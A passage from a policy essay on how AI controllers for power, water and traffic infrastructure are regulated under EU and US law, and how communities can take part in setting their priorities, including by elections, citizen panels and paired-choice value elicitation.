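| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analyzing traffic flow without changing the lights |
| Water | Sensing pressure in the supply network | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance, where separate safety systems keep working |
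| Electricity | Spotting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand to optimize the grid, or warning the control room of a likely outage |

The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. Software that spots anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports critical decisions, but not if it flags them for a human operator to check, because it then "exists to enrich the decision-making process". Both kinds of software advise a person, so a utility with an alarm assistant like EPRI's could find support for either classification. The Commission also treats a tool that forecasts grid imbalances, for example at 15-minute intervals, as not high-risk. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability but sees no direct link between the tool and the harm.

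The exclusion of optimizing systems matters most for fairness. In a drought, a water company might use an AI controller to set each district's water pressure, with the aim of keeping pumping costs low. Because lifting water takes energy, the controller would cut pressure first in the district on the hill, without any pipe bursting. The controller probably would not be high-risk, because its purpose is to save money, although an AI sensor that measures the pressure could be.

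Traffic signals are a partial exception. Software that adjusts the lights counts as high-risk, and one of the Commission's examples is a control system that can give some road users priority over others. But the Commission's reasons are collisions, gridlock and blocked ambulances, and a signal could avoid causing any of these and still keep pedestrians waiting for five minutes.

The narrow reading has a reasonable defense. The Act takes its structure from product safety law, and applying the full set of duties to every tool that lowers an energy bill would burden small utilities for little gain in safety. But the classification is of very little use to a town deciding which systems deserve its attention. The test suggested earlier, changing a setting to see whether losses move from one group to another, would immediately identify the drought controller.

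The guidelines may still change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, says that the Commission extended its consultation to July 23, 2026, and promised a final version by the end of the year. No adoption had been reported by early December. Even the final version will not be binding because, as the European Commission notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy nevertheless expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so an operator that departs from them will need to document its reasons.

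### What people affected by infrastructure AI cannot demand

High-risk status puts most of the work on the provider, which must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and document the result. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, points out that the wording leaves a lot of discretion. The measures must be "appropriate" and the remaining risk "acceptable", but the company selling the system is the first to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

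Technical standards are supposed to narrow that discretion. If a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to comply. Private standards bodies write them, and Gill-Pedro cites research finding that large companies have a disproportionate say in these bodies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard, on quality management, was out by October 2026.

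Elsewhere the Act looks at AI from the side of the people it affects. Here it exempts infrastructure three times.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must list the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they risk, the human oversight in place, and what the organization will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. A specification for load shedding would need much of the same information, but Article 27 exempts systems under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure.

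Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article has the same exemption for critical infrastructure systems.

Article 49 requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which is open to the public, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Providers of infrastructure systems register with national authorities instead.

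Suppose a man on a home ventilator loses power after a designated grid company follows the advice of a high-risk AI system. The AI Act did not require the company to consider in advance how a power cut would affect people like him. He cannot require the company to explain the system's role, and he will not find the system in the EU database. He may have claims under other laws, such as consumer protection or discrimination law, but he would have to bring them without this information.

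How much he has lost is debatable. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) observe in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that the Act sets no explicit penalty for ignoring Article 27, even where it applies. The article also doesn't require anyone to consult the people affected. A recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, states only that deployers "could involve" them. Lasek-Markey and Hogan also stress that the provider must still assess risks to rights. However, a provider sells to many utilities and can hardly know which circuit serves the man's street. Losing the right to an explanation is probably more serious, because he could have used it himself.

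Articles 27 and 86 give no reason for leaving infrastructure out. Standard Intelligence's *EU database registration*, another vendor's guide, attributes the separate register to the sensitivity of the systems and to national security. Those concerns are a sensible reason to keep software that protects power stations off a public list, but a poor reason to skip the impact assessment, because a deployer sends its results to a supervisory authority and does not have to publish them.

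Gill-Pedro's account of Article 27 suggests another reason. He describes the systems it covers as ones that make predictions or evaluations about people, for instance in hiring, immigration or policing, where a wrong decision can badly affect one person's life. A grid controller evaluates circuits and keeps no records on individuals. But its decisions about a circuit affect everyone connected to it, and part of the danger is that it has no information about the ventilator.

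The legal position might change if a utility used AI to judge which individual households deserved protection, because another part of Annex III covers access to essential services and benefits, and systems listed there do not share the infrastructure exemptions. That would be odd, since a utility that carefully assessed each household could face more duties than one that cut off whole streets without doing so.

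### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of mid-2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. The Parliament's briefing cites late standards as one reason for the delay and lists the slow creation of national authorities among the problems the amendment addressed.

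Law firms disagree about the cut-off date for exempting existing systems from the high-risk rules. McCann FitzGerald advises that systems in use before December 2, 2027, will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but that those used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* says the cut-off is still August 2, 2026, because the drafters postponed the rules without changing the exemption's date. A private utility that buys a system between August 2026 and December 2027 would be unwise to count on the exemption. The cheapest protection is a contract that makes the vendor responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements whenever they apply.

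### Freedom to assess more widely, or to refuse

Anyone exempt from a duty can still do the work voluntarily. Gill-Pedro argues that public authorities in the EU are free to assess any AI system as thoroughly as they like and to reject it.

EU law limits what national governments can add to the AI Act's requirements. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to keep its internal market working, so it gives providers one set of rules for the whole Union. Gill-Pedro reads those rules as both a minimum and a maximum, so a member state that demanded stricter safety features before a vendor could sell there would be creating a trade barrier, which the vendor could challenge in court.

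Gill-Pedro argues that deployers are in a different position because nothing obliges them to deploy. He draws on *Keck*, a 1993 case in which the Court of Justice separated rules about a product itself, such as its ingredients, from rules about how shops sell it, such as opening hours. Rules of the second kind generally fall outside EU free-movement law if they treat domestic and imported goods alike. Gill-Pedro puts an authority's decision about whether to use AI in this second group. Later cases brought some measures that influence what consumers buy back under EU law, but he replies that an authority declining to buy a system is itself a consumer.

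If he is right, a vendor has no claim under EU law against a city that rejects its controller, even if the controller meets every requirement of the Act. The city also does not have to consider the EU's wish to promote AI. He compares the vendor to Swedish meat producers, who would like people to eat meat but have no right to be consulted when a university adds vegetarian dishes to its menu.

He says the authority must not favor domestic suppliers or make a decision that amounts to a complete ban on AI. If authorities coordinated their refusals in order to protect a national market, his argument might also no longer cover them.

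No court has ruled on this argument, and the Act's first recital poses a problem for it, since the recital says the Act prevents member states from restricting the use of AI unless the Act authorizes them to. Gill-Pedro's examples are also far from infrastructure. One is a local authority that worries its spam filter might discard emails from suicidal residents and wants to assess the risk, although the Act does not require it to. A city-owned water company seems to be in a similar position. The cases may differ because legislators exempted infrastructure on purpose and merely passed over spam filters, but the exemption only removes an obligation, and nothing in Article 27 forbids an assessment.

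The argument helps a city most when the city runs the service itself. A private company running the service can make the same choice, but the city cannot make it for the company. The city's best opportunity comes when it awards or renews a contract, and Lasek-Markey and Hogan mention procurement as a way impact assessments could reach private firms. A city could require bidders to supply the information listed in Article 27 and the disparity ratio their controller produces in a simulated shortage.

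A town that is free to refuse the software is not necessarily free to decide who loses power. A 2017 EU regulation on grid emergencies sets the frequencies at which automatic disconnection must begin (49 hertz in continental Europe) and how much demand it must eventually be able to cut. A 2019 regulation requires each member state to have a plan for electricity crises that says when the operator will cut demand manually and which categories of users national law protects from disconnection. A European town that wants to protect ventilator users should check its national plan first. If the plan does not list them as protected, the town needs a change in national rules or a local measure that does not affect the grid, such as paying for home batteries.

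### Who governs a utility in the United States

American utility law, which long predates machine learning, divides authority by what equipment does and who owns it. It mostly does not distinguish between decisions made by operators and those made by software.

The Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, and leaves local distribution and retail service to the states. FERC also approves the reliability standards that became mandatory after the 2003 blackout. These standards cover the bulk power system (the larger generators and the high-voltage network), and they bind city-owned utilities and cooperatives that are otherwise largely outside FERC's authority. A utility is responsible for breaking a standard even if an AI model made the choice.

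In a severe shortage, the operator of the wider grid tells each utility how much load to shed, and the utility chooses which circuits to cut. A federal standard requires emergency plans to avoid, as far as possible, manually cutting circuits that serve designated critical loads. It does not rank ordinary neighborhoods or specify whether a house with a ventilator is a critical load.

State utility commissions regulate much of the rest, at least for investor-owned companies, which serve roughly seven in ten US electricity customers. Commissions approve these companies' rates and terms of service and can investigate how they operate. Texas commission rules let people who depend on electrically powered life support register as critical care customers, but registration does not guarantee uninterrupted power. In 2026, the New York commission ordered an inventory of AI uses, which shows that a regulator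 can oversee AI under its ordinary powers, without an AI statute.

A town served by an investor-owned company has little direct say over the controller. It can take part in the commission's proceedings and bargain when the company needs to renew its franchise, the permission to run lines along the town's streets. It usually cannot order the company to change which circuits lose power first.

If the city owns the utility, the council or a board sets the policy. Most states let these utilities govern themselves, but in some, including Wisconsin, the state commission also regulates them. A cooperative belongs to its customers, who elect its board, often on a low turnout. State oversight of cooperatives also varies, and Kentucky's commission regulates many of them. Where the state leaves the decision to the council or cooperative board, it can adopt the rule on ventilator users by a single vote,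 while a town with a private supplier would have to seek that rule from the state. The utility must still shed as much load as the grid operator orders.

Most states enforce the federal minimum standards for drinking water, and the local utility decides how to comply. States also adopt a national manual for traffic signals, sometimes with changes. In both cases, the law mainly sets safety requirements and leaves the controller's objective to the people who run the service.

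### State AI laws and the federal effort to override them

A few states have begun to regulate infrastructure AI directly. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, taking account of a recognized framework such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. They may write the policy after deployment. The duty is light and covers risk in general, not who should be served first or whether residents may see the policy.

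The rest of the Montana act instead limits government, allowing restrictions on the private use of computing only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is a demanding legal test. A Montana city could presumably still set rules for its own utility, because they would cover the city's own equipment. An ordinance restricting a private company's use of AI would be easier to challenge.

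A 2024 California law directs the state's emergency services office to analyze the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. The analysis informs the state but does not regulate utilities.

The number of state laws on AI in general rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to a count cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). These laws can be short-lived. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026.

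In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not enacted an override. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the proposals they reviewed focus on AI development and exempt state governments' own purchases. They conclude that each state will probably still decide what its residents can do about the state's own AI.

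This reasoning applies only partly to utilities. A state agency that runs a water system looks safe under such an exemption. A private utility is not a state government, so whether a state law about its AI survives would depend on the exact wording of any federal override. Rules that never mention AI are the least exposed to an override, and a commission or council will not have to rewrite them when the software changes. For example, "No district may lose more than 1.2 times the average share of its demand" applies equally to a spreadsheet, a human dispatcher and a neural network.

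A rule can also exist without the people it affects being able to enforce it. Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 AI governance documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. They distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. For example, North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. The state's requirements to track its own AI systems were in force, while its procedures for challenging and correcting those systems were still largely advisory. Gaikwad and colleagues call this pattern "visibility-first governance".

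For infrastructure AI, the EU's national registers and New York's inventory inform officials, but neither gives customers a way to contest a setting. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest four questions about any rule: who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. A utility can answer the last two in its specification, even where the law leaves them open, by naming an office that takes complaints about the controller and a person who can change it.

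### Who may set what

The table applies mainly to electricity. "Governing body" means the state commission for an investor-owned utility and usually the council or board for a city-owned utility or a cooperative.

| Decision | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| When automatic power cuts begin | EU grid rules | Federally approved standards and regional plans |
| How much load to shed in a shortage | Grid operators, under the national plan | Operator of the wider grid |
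| Which customers have special protection | National law | Governing body, within state law and federal reliability standards |
| Order of cuts among everyone else | Local network operator, within national rules | Utility, under its governing body |
| Safety duties of the AI vendor | The EU, with little room for national additions | States, unless Congress overrides them |
| Whether to use AI at all | The operator (for public authorities, on Gill-Pedro's argument) | Utility, under its governing body |
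| Assessment of effects on residents' rights | Voluntary for the operator | Voluntary, unless the state or governing body requires it |
| Explanation to an affected customer | No right under the AI Act, but the operator can offer one | No general right, but the state or governing body can create one |
| The controller's objective and its weights | The operator, within all of the above | Utility, under its governing body |

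## Deciding who takes part, and with what power

A utility's governing body makes many of the local choices in that table, so it matters whom that body answers to. An electric cooperative answers to people with accounts, a city council to registered voters, and some water districts to landowners. Any of these electorates can leave out people whom a shortage would hurt badly. Before a town asks residents to help set a controller's priorities, it has to decide which residents to ask and how much power to give them.

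### Drawing the boundary

Most utilities start from the billing list because they already have it, but it lists accounts rather than people. Smith (2026), in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*, gives the example of four people in a duplex who share one meter and so have one vote between them in their cooperative's elections. Conversely, members of a Texas cooperative have complained that businesses with many meters get many votes.

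It is better to start by listing everyone whose losses depend on the controller's settings, whether or not they pay a bill. For a reservoir, the list includes people downstream who buy their water from another supplier. For a power line that can start a wildfire, it includes people who live along the route. For a traffic signal, it includes pedestrians, who are not anyone's customers.

People who depend on medical equipment may lose the most in a power cut, but there are too few of them to win a vote, and widening the electorate would not increase their share. They therefore need a guaranteed seat and protections that do not depend on a majority. The utility may not know who they are, since a register lists only those who applied.

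Future users cannot take part, so somebody has to speak for them, though that person can only guess what they would want. For example, a pump controller that keeps today's bills low by draining an aquifer leaves less water for people who are now children or not yet born. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot overturn their decisions.

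### One election, two majorities in Phoenix

The Salt River Project supplies water and power in and around Phoenix, Arizona. It has about 1.1 million power customers, but only landowners can vote for its board, according to Axios' *Clean energy team prevails in SRP board election* (2026). Votes for most seats are weighted by acreage, so an owner of ten acres has many times the voting power of someone with a small house lot. For two at-large seats, each landowner has one vote.

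In April 2026, a slate of candidates who favored renewable energy ran against a business-backed slate. The business-backed candidate for president won by 5,401 acre-votes to 3,994, according to SRP's *2026 Unofficial District Election Results Summary* (2026). The renewable-energy candidate for one at-large seat won by 23,384 votes to 12,172. The business-backed slate also won the vice presidency, and the renewable-energy slate won the other at-large seat.

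The candidates were different people, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap. Acreage voting also did not always favor the business side. Arizona Capitol Times' *Clean energy majority takes over SRP board, Turning Point falls short* reports that the renewable-energy slate concentrated on the acreage seats in three voting areas and won all three. Still, a slate that took about 66 percent of the vote when counted per person and 43 percent when counted by acreage would probably have won the presidency if that race had also been counted per person.

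Neither count includes renters, who make up about 60 percent of customers, according to an estimate on Not Our Water's anonymous campaign page, *Acres flipped the only races Clean Energy lost* (2026). Residents with little or no land challenged the system in court, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it five to four in *Ball v. James* (1981), reasoning that the district's main job was the narrow one of storing and delivering water to landowners.

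Suppose the board had to choose, during a summer power shortage, between keeping irrigation pumps running and keeping apartments cool. If votes were weighted by acreage, the majority might protect the pumps. If each landowner had one vote, the majority would probably care more about houses, and if renters could also vote, the majority might put apartments first.

### Indigenous consent and data

Many Indigenous peoples have their own governments, treaties and water rights, some older than the utility, so treating them as one more group of customers is a mistake. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls on states to consult them through their own representative institutions in order to obtain their free and informed consent before approving a project that affects their lands, water or other resources. The declaration does not bind states by itself, and governments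 disagree about whether withholding consent amounts to a veto.

If a new controller changes how a dam releases water through a tribe's land, the utility or the state has to approach the tribe's government before the decision and be prepared for it to refuse. Giving one tribal member a seat on a citizens' panel does not meet this standard.

Communities may also claim authority over data about them. Rules for open data mostly aim to make data easy to find and reuse. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) to cover what those rules left out. Electricity readings from a reservation can show when homes are empty or when a community gathers for a ceremony. Under the principle of authority to control, the tribe would decide whether a vendor may train a model on those readings, even if every household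 had already consented.

Māori groups in New Zealand have put similar claims into practice with language data. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes protocols under which the community controls how others share the data and leads the labeling. Applying this idea to utility data would be new and harder, because a grid operator needs some readings immediately to keep the system stable. An agreement could allow that use and still forbid training AI on the data or reselling it without permission.

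### Elected boards

Elections give a board clear authority and a fixed date on which people can remove it. The roughly 900 electric cooperatives in the United States provide the best evidence on how this works for a utility. In *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016), ILSR, a group that campaigns for local energy, used federal data for 2006 to 2011 and put turnout below 10 percent at more than 70 percent of cooperatives.

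Turnout in recent cooperative elections varies, but most figures are low. Interlochen Public Radio (2026) reports turnout as low as 10 percent at some Michigan cooperatives. A southern Maryland cooperative with more than 170,000 connections received just over 8,300 votes in 2025, or about one for every 20 connections (Southern Maryland Chronicle, *Over 8300 vote in SMECO election*, 2025). Turnout was much higher at LPEA, a Colorado cooperative, reaching 25.3 percent in the year it introduced online voting (Pagosa Daily Post, *LPEA Announces Board Election Results*). It fell to 21 percent the next year, when LPEA again offered online voting (LPEA, 2026).

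Smith blames the boards for much of the low turnout. Some collect proxy votes, which let one member vote for another, and some put obstacles in front of challengers. If too few members attend for a valid election, the sitting directors usually stay on. ILSR also found more innocent causes, such as members not knowing they are members. The chair of Kauai's cooperative in Hawaii, where turnout averaged 31 percent, told ILSR that people might stay home because they are content, feel powerless, or do not feel competent to choose.

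In 2009, Jackson Energy, a cooperative in Kentucky, held its first contested board election in 71 years. The cooperative had collected hundreds of proxies and handed them to members at the meeting, and the challenger lost by 740 votes to 151. But the cooperative soon banned proxy votes and tried out the efficiency loans he had campaigned for. In 2013, a newcomer defeated a sitting director.

Elections have also left many of the people these utilities serve underrepresented on their boards. Smith cites a 2021 survey of 313 cooperatives in twelve Southern states, in which 87 percent of directors were men. Only 6.3 percent of directors were Black, compared with 20 percent of the states' population. That comparison is rough because cooperatives do not serve whole states. In the areas that two Alabama cooperatives serve, about 40 percent of people are Black, but only three of the 18 directors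 are.

An elected board has a moderate cost. When ILSR wrote, directors' pay ranged from a few thousand dollars a year to more than $50,000, on top of the cost of the election. Low turnout makes a board easy to capture for reformers or anyone else who organizes. Once outside groups took an interest in the Salt River Project, the number of ballots rose from about 7,500 in 2024 to 36,000 in 2026.

### Random selection, community groups and open meetings

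Random selection avoids the problem of who turns out to vote. Organizers invite people by lottery and adjust the group to match the population in age, income and other traits, much as Taiwan did with its 447 participants. Members then hear evidence and discuss it. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, warns that this approach can dilute the concerns of the people a system affects most.

If one resident in a thousand depends on powered medical equipment, a random panel of 100 has about a 90 percent chance of including none of them, and even a panel of 447 has about a 64 percent chance. Random panels are also expensive. Climate Assembly UK, which brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020, had a budget of about £520,000, or roughly £4,800 per member. A town could run a smaller panel for much less, but it would still need to pay for recruitment, facilitators and members' time.

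Community organizations can reach people a lottery misses. A disability group will know ventilator users by name, and a tenants' association will know which buildings overheat. These organizations can also pursue a problem for years, as local pastors and their partners did in Flint by repeatedly returning to court. A panel that met for six weekends could not have done this. Young notes that such long partnerships are hard to apply to commercial AI sold across the world, but a single utility serves the same residents in a fixed territory for decades.

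Partnerships miss people who belong to no organization, and a group's leaders may not share its members' views. Most of the expense is staff time over many years. If the utility pays for that time, the group may hesitate to criticize it, so a grant from the city or regulator is safer.

Open meetings cost the utility least because they shift the expense to attendees. Gilman observes in *Democratizing AI* that people at public hearings tend to be better off, while others are working odd hours or looking after children. Moving a meeting to the evening and providing childcare, food and interpreters will bring in more of them, but it will also cost the utility more.

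A mix of methods seems best for deciding the order of power cuts. Organizations could nominate people for seats reserved for those with the most to lose, a lottery could fill the rest, and the elected board could adopt the resulting order and answer for it. Open meetings still help catch mistakes, since anyone may know about a clinic missing from the map.

### From Scandinavian unions to Arnstein's ladder

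Participatory design, in which people help design the technology they will use, began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. In Norway, the iron and metal workers' union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study how computers would change its members' jobs. Unions then negotiated agreements that entitled workers to information about new systems and to their own representatives to deal with those systems. Young says the methods have since shifted from giving workers power toward improving products.

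In the early projects, the workshops had the backing of a union that could bargain and, if necessary, strike. Customers of a monopoly utility cannot strike and usually cannot switch suppliers, so their power has to come from a rule.

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban programs, published an eight-rung scale for judging how much power participants have. The examples below apply the rungs to decisions about the order in which a utility cuts off electricity.

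| Rung | What the utility might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Put residents on a committee so that it can cite their support for a finished plan |
| 2. Therapy | Treat objections as anxiety and hold sessions to calm people down |
| 3. Informing | Publish the order and offer no way to reply |
| 4. Consultation | Hold a survey or hearing and remain free to ignore it |
| 5. Placation | Give residents two seats on a committee of eleven |
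| 6. Partnership | Change the order only when residents' representatives also agree |
| 7. Delegated power | Let a residents' panel decide the order within fixed limits |
| 8. Citizen control | Answer to residents who govern the utility and hire its managers |

Arnstein called rungs 3 to 5 tokenism and counted only the top three as citizen power. A utility need not aim for the top rung on every setting. For example, it only needs to inform people about the grid frequency at which automatic power cuts begin, since no town can choose its own. Formal rules can also overstate how much power people have. A cooperative's bylaws put it on rung 8 even if one member in 20 votes and the directors choose their own successors.

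### Three recent proposals for AI

The position paper *The Right to AI* extends Arnstein's idea by arguing that people whose lives AI shapes have a right to help govern it, including its objectives and the risks it may take. Mushkani and colleagues divide current practice into four tiers, in which people are only consumers, companies collect their feedback, governments regulate on their behalf, or citizens control the system. They also reviewed nine participatory projects and found that many shared knowledge more readily than power.

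One of the nine, WeBuildAI, addressed a problem similar to load shedding. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff designed an algorithm to decide who would receive donations. In a test on historical data, the algorithm gave organizations serving poorer communities with limited access to food higher priority than the earlier human-led methods had. That is encouraging, but none of the nine projects involved a controller for a physical network, where a bad rule can cause damage within seconds. Mushkani and colleagues accept that in fields such as aviation, communities should set the overall aims while specialists handle technical parameters. The same division would suit a power grid.

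The second proposal spreads participation over a system's whole life. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes five phases that citizens, specialists and engineers would share. Residents would help define the problem (co-framing), choose the data and type of model (co-design), review results during development (co-implementation), test the system before and during its launch (co-deployment), and take part in later audits that could end in its withdrawal (co-maintenance). For a water-pressure controller, co-framing would happen before the tender, when residents could still say they would rather the utility fixed its leaks.

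Mushkani and colleagues based this on a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal in 2024, with 20 participants: nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates. They wanted authority to move closer to affected communities, and the life cycle includes community vetoes. But no lay citizens took part, and nobody has tried the life cycle in practice. The team acknowledges both limits, and says it did not examine how a community veto would fit with an organization's accountability. A utility would need to know, because it remains legally responsible for the supply.

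*Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for a one-day workshop of 40 to 60 people, so it has no results of its own. The researchers concede that there is limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. Their most useful suggestion for a utility is to write participation into the vendor's contract, since most public agencies buy their AI. Amsterdam is testing purchasing rules that require vendors to show how they will engage citizens.

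### Participation for show, and how to prevent it

Critics worry that taking part can leave residents worse off than being ignored. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing" and cites city planning, where some authorities require workshops before granting a permit and experts then disregard what participants say. A utility that has held such a workshop can tell the family of a ventilator user that the community approved the plan.

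Sloane and colleagues also argue that much participation is unpaid work. People supply the data that trains a model, often without knowing it. For example, a utility might train a forecasting model on customers' meter readings and then describe the system as reflecting their needs.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Most projects consulted people about particular details but did not let them make the main design decisions. Many researchers wanted to share more power but ran short of time and money, and some used human or algorithmic proxies in place of the people affected. Ordinary commercial practice is probably no better, since even these projects presented themselves as participatory.

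One reply is to make the result binding. Saxena and colleagues note that by 2021 at least 20 US jurisdictions had passed ordinances establishing public oversight of police purchases of surveillance technology. A council could similarly require approval from a residents' panel for any change in the order of power cuts.

Pay and expert help address the gap in resources. A participant in the Montréal workshops said monthly meetings were sustainable "only if the budget covers childcare and travel". Gilman cites studies of environmental programs in which giving communities technical advisers raised public confidence and improved decisions. For a controller, the adviser should be an engineer who can rerun the simulation with the panel's own settings. Otherwise residents can only choose among options the vendor prepared.

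The strongest safeguard is the power to reject the system. In 2019, the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn planned to replace tenants' keys with facial recognition. Tenants protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and he dropped the plan. Nobody had offered them a part in the decision, and Gilman thinks asking them earlier might have avoided the dispute.

Rejecting an AI system settles less when the system would run infrastructure. The Brooklyn tenants kept their keys and lost nothing, but a town that rejects a load-shedding controller still has to cut power to someone in the next shortage, probably using an old list that residents never approved either. A panel with the power to reject a system should therefore also see what the existing settings do and be able to change them.

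### How an outsider can tell

Delgado and colleagues suggest asking why an organization wants participation, what is open to decision, who takes part, and in what form. The organization may give answers that flatter itself, so it helps to check them against documents.

- **Dates.** If the utility signed the vendor's contract before residents first met, they had no chance to reject the system.
- **Wording of the mandate.** A panel that "advises" is on Arnstein's fourth or fifth rung. One with real power has a rule for what happens when it says no.
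- **Changes made.** Boston has documented how public input altered its project plans. If a panel has met for two years and nobody can name a setting that it changed, it is probably decorative.
- **Control of the agenda.** The Salt River Project's president sets the board's agenda even when the other side has the majority. If the utility alone chooses a panel's topics, or can dismiss its members, it can keep the difficult settings away from them.
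- **Budget.** Look for payments to members and for an engineer whom the panel chose and can replace.
- **Attendance.** Compare the names in the minutes with the list of people whose losses change when the setting does. If the plan can cut off ventilator users and none of them, nor anyone they chose, was in the room, the panel's approval says little about whether they accept it.

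## Finding out what people value and what they would give up

Even a panel with the right members can produce nothing an engineer can use if the questions are too general. If a utility asks whether the grid should protect vulnerable people, almost everyone will say yes, but engineers can't set the controller from that answer. A useful question makes people choose between things they cannot all have, such as whether to shorten one block's power cut by lengthening another's.

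Researchers have mostly used paired choices, group discussion and written principles. Paired choices produce numerical weights that can go into a controller's objective. Discussion produces limits and priorities, along with people's reasons for them. Somebody still has to translate written principles into settings.

### Paired choices

Suppose a utility shows residents two blocks, A and B, tells them that one must lose power for two hours, and asks which to keep on. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns the answers into a strength for each block. The chance that a randomly chosen resident picks A is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths:

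P(A over B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If 75 percent of residents put A before B, A's strength is three times B's. If B is twice as strong as a third block, C, then A is six times as strong as C, and the model predicts that six residents in seven would put A before C, even if nobody has compared the two. Real answers rarely fit these ratios exactly, so software estimates the strengths that best match them.

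A city has too many blocks to compare one by one, so analysts usually describe each block by a few features and estimate a weight for each feature. The natural logarithm of the odds that a resident chooses block A over block B then equals the weighted sum of the differences between their features. Suppose 90 percent of residents would keep the power on in a block with a ventilator user rather than in an otherwise identical block without one. The odds are 9 to 1, so a ventilator user has a weight of about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. If 60 percent would favor the larger of two blocks that differ only by 100 homes, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and 100 homes have a weight of about 0.41. One ventilator user then counts for as much as about 540 homes.

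A controller with these weights in its objective would cut off the ventilator user whenever the other block had 600 more homes. If the community regards that person's supply as a right, it belongs in a constraint, and the weights should apply only to the choices the constraint allows.

The strengths also measure how many people agree, not how much they care. If 99 percent of residents slightly preferred block A, the model would make A 99 times as strong as B.

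*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to limit both problems. In a kidney exchange, patients who have willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm finds the swaps. The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should count. Age, health habits such as drinking, and general health came up most often. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients in all 28 possible pairs. The table shows five of the eight.

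| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Share of comparisons won | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The top score is more than four times the second, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the top-scoring patient four times as important. They also had no data on whether people would save two patients of one kind over three of another. Their algorithm therefore first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose among the ways of reaching that number.

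In simulations of five years of matching, the new algorithm and the standard one each found a match for about 62 percent of patients. But the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Almost all of the difference was among patients with hard-to-match blood types, who already had the fewest chances of a match. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers that kept the same ranking, the results hardly changed.

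A utility could copy this structure by first meeting its constraints, then cutting as little power as possible, and then using residents' ranking to choose among the remaining options. It should not take the weights for that ranking from a quick online survey. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their survey's weights in a real kidney exchange, because their participants may not have represented the public and had no expert advice about, for example, the outlook for a patient with skin cancer in remission.

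### Letting people check their own weights

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went further by building a separate model of each participant for a food-donation algorithm. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose dispatchers match surplus food with organizations that need it. Dispatchers had often chosen recipients for convenience, and 20 percent of the recipient organizations were getting 70 percent of the donations.

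The 23 participants each answered 40 to 50 paired questions about recipients described by factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted each person's answers with the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, saw where these disagreed with their fitted model, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the model and five chose their own rules.

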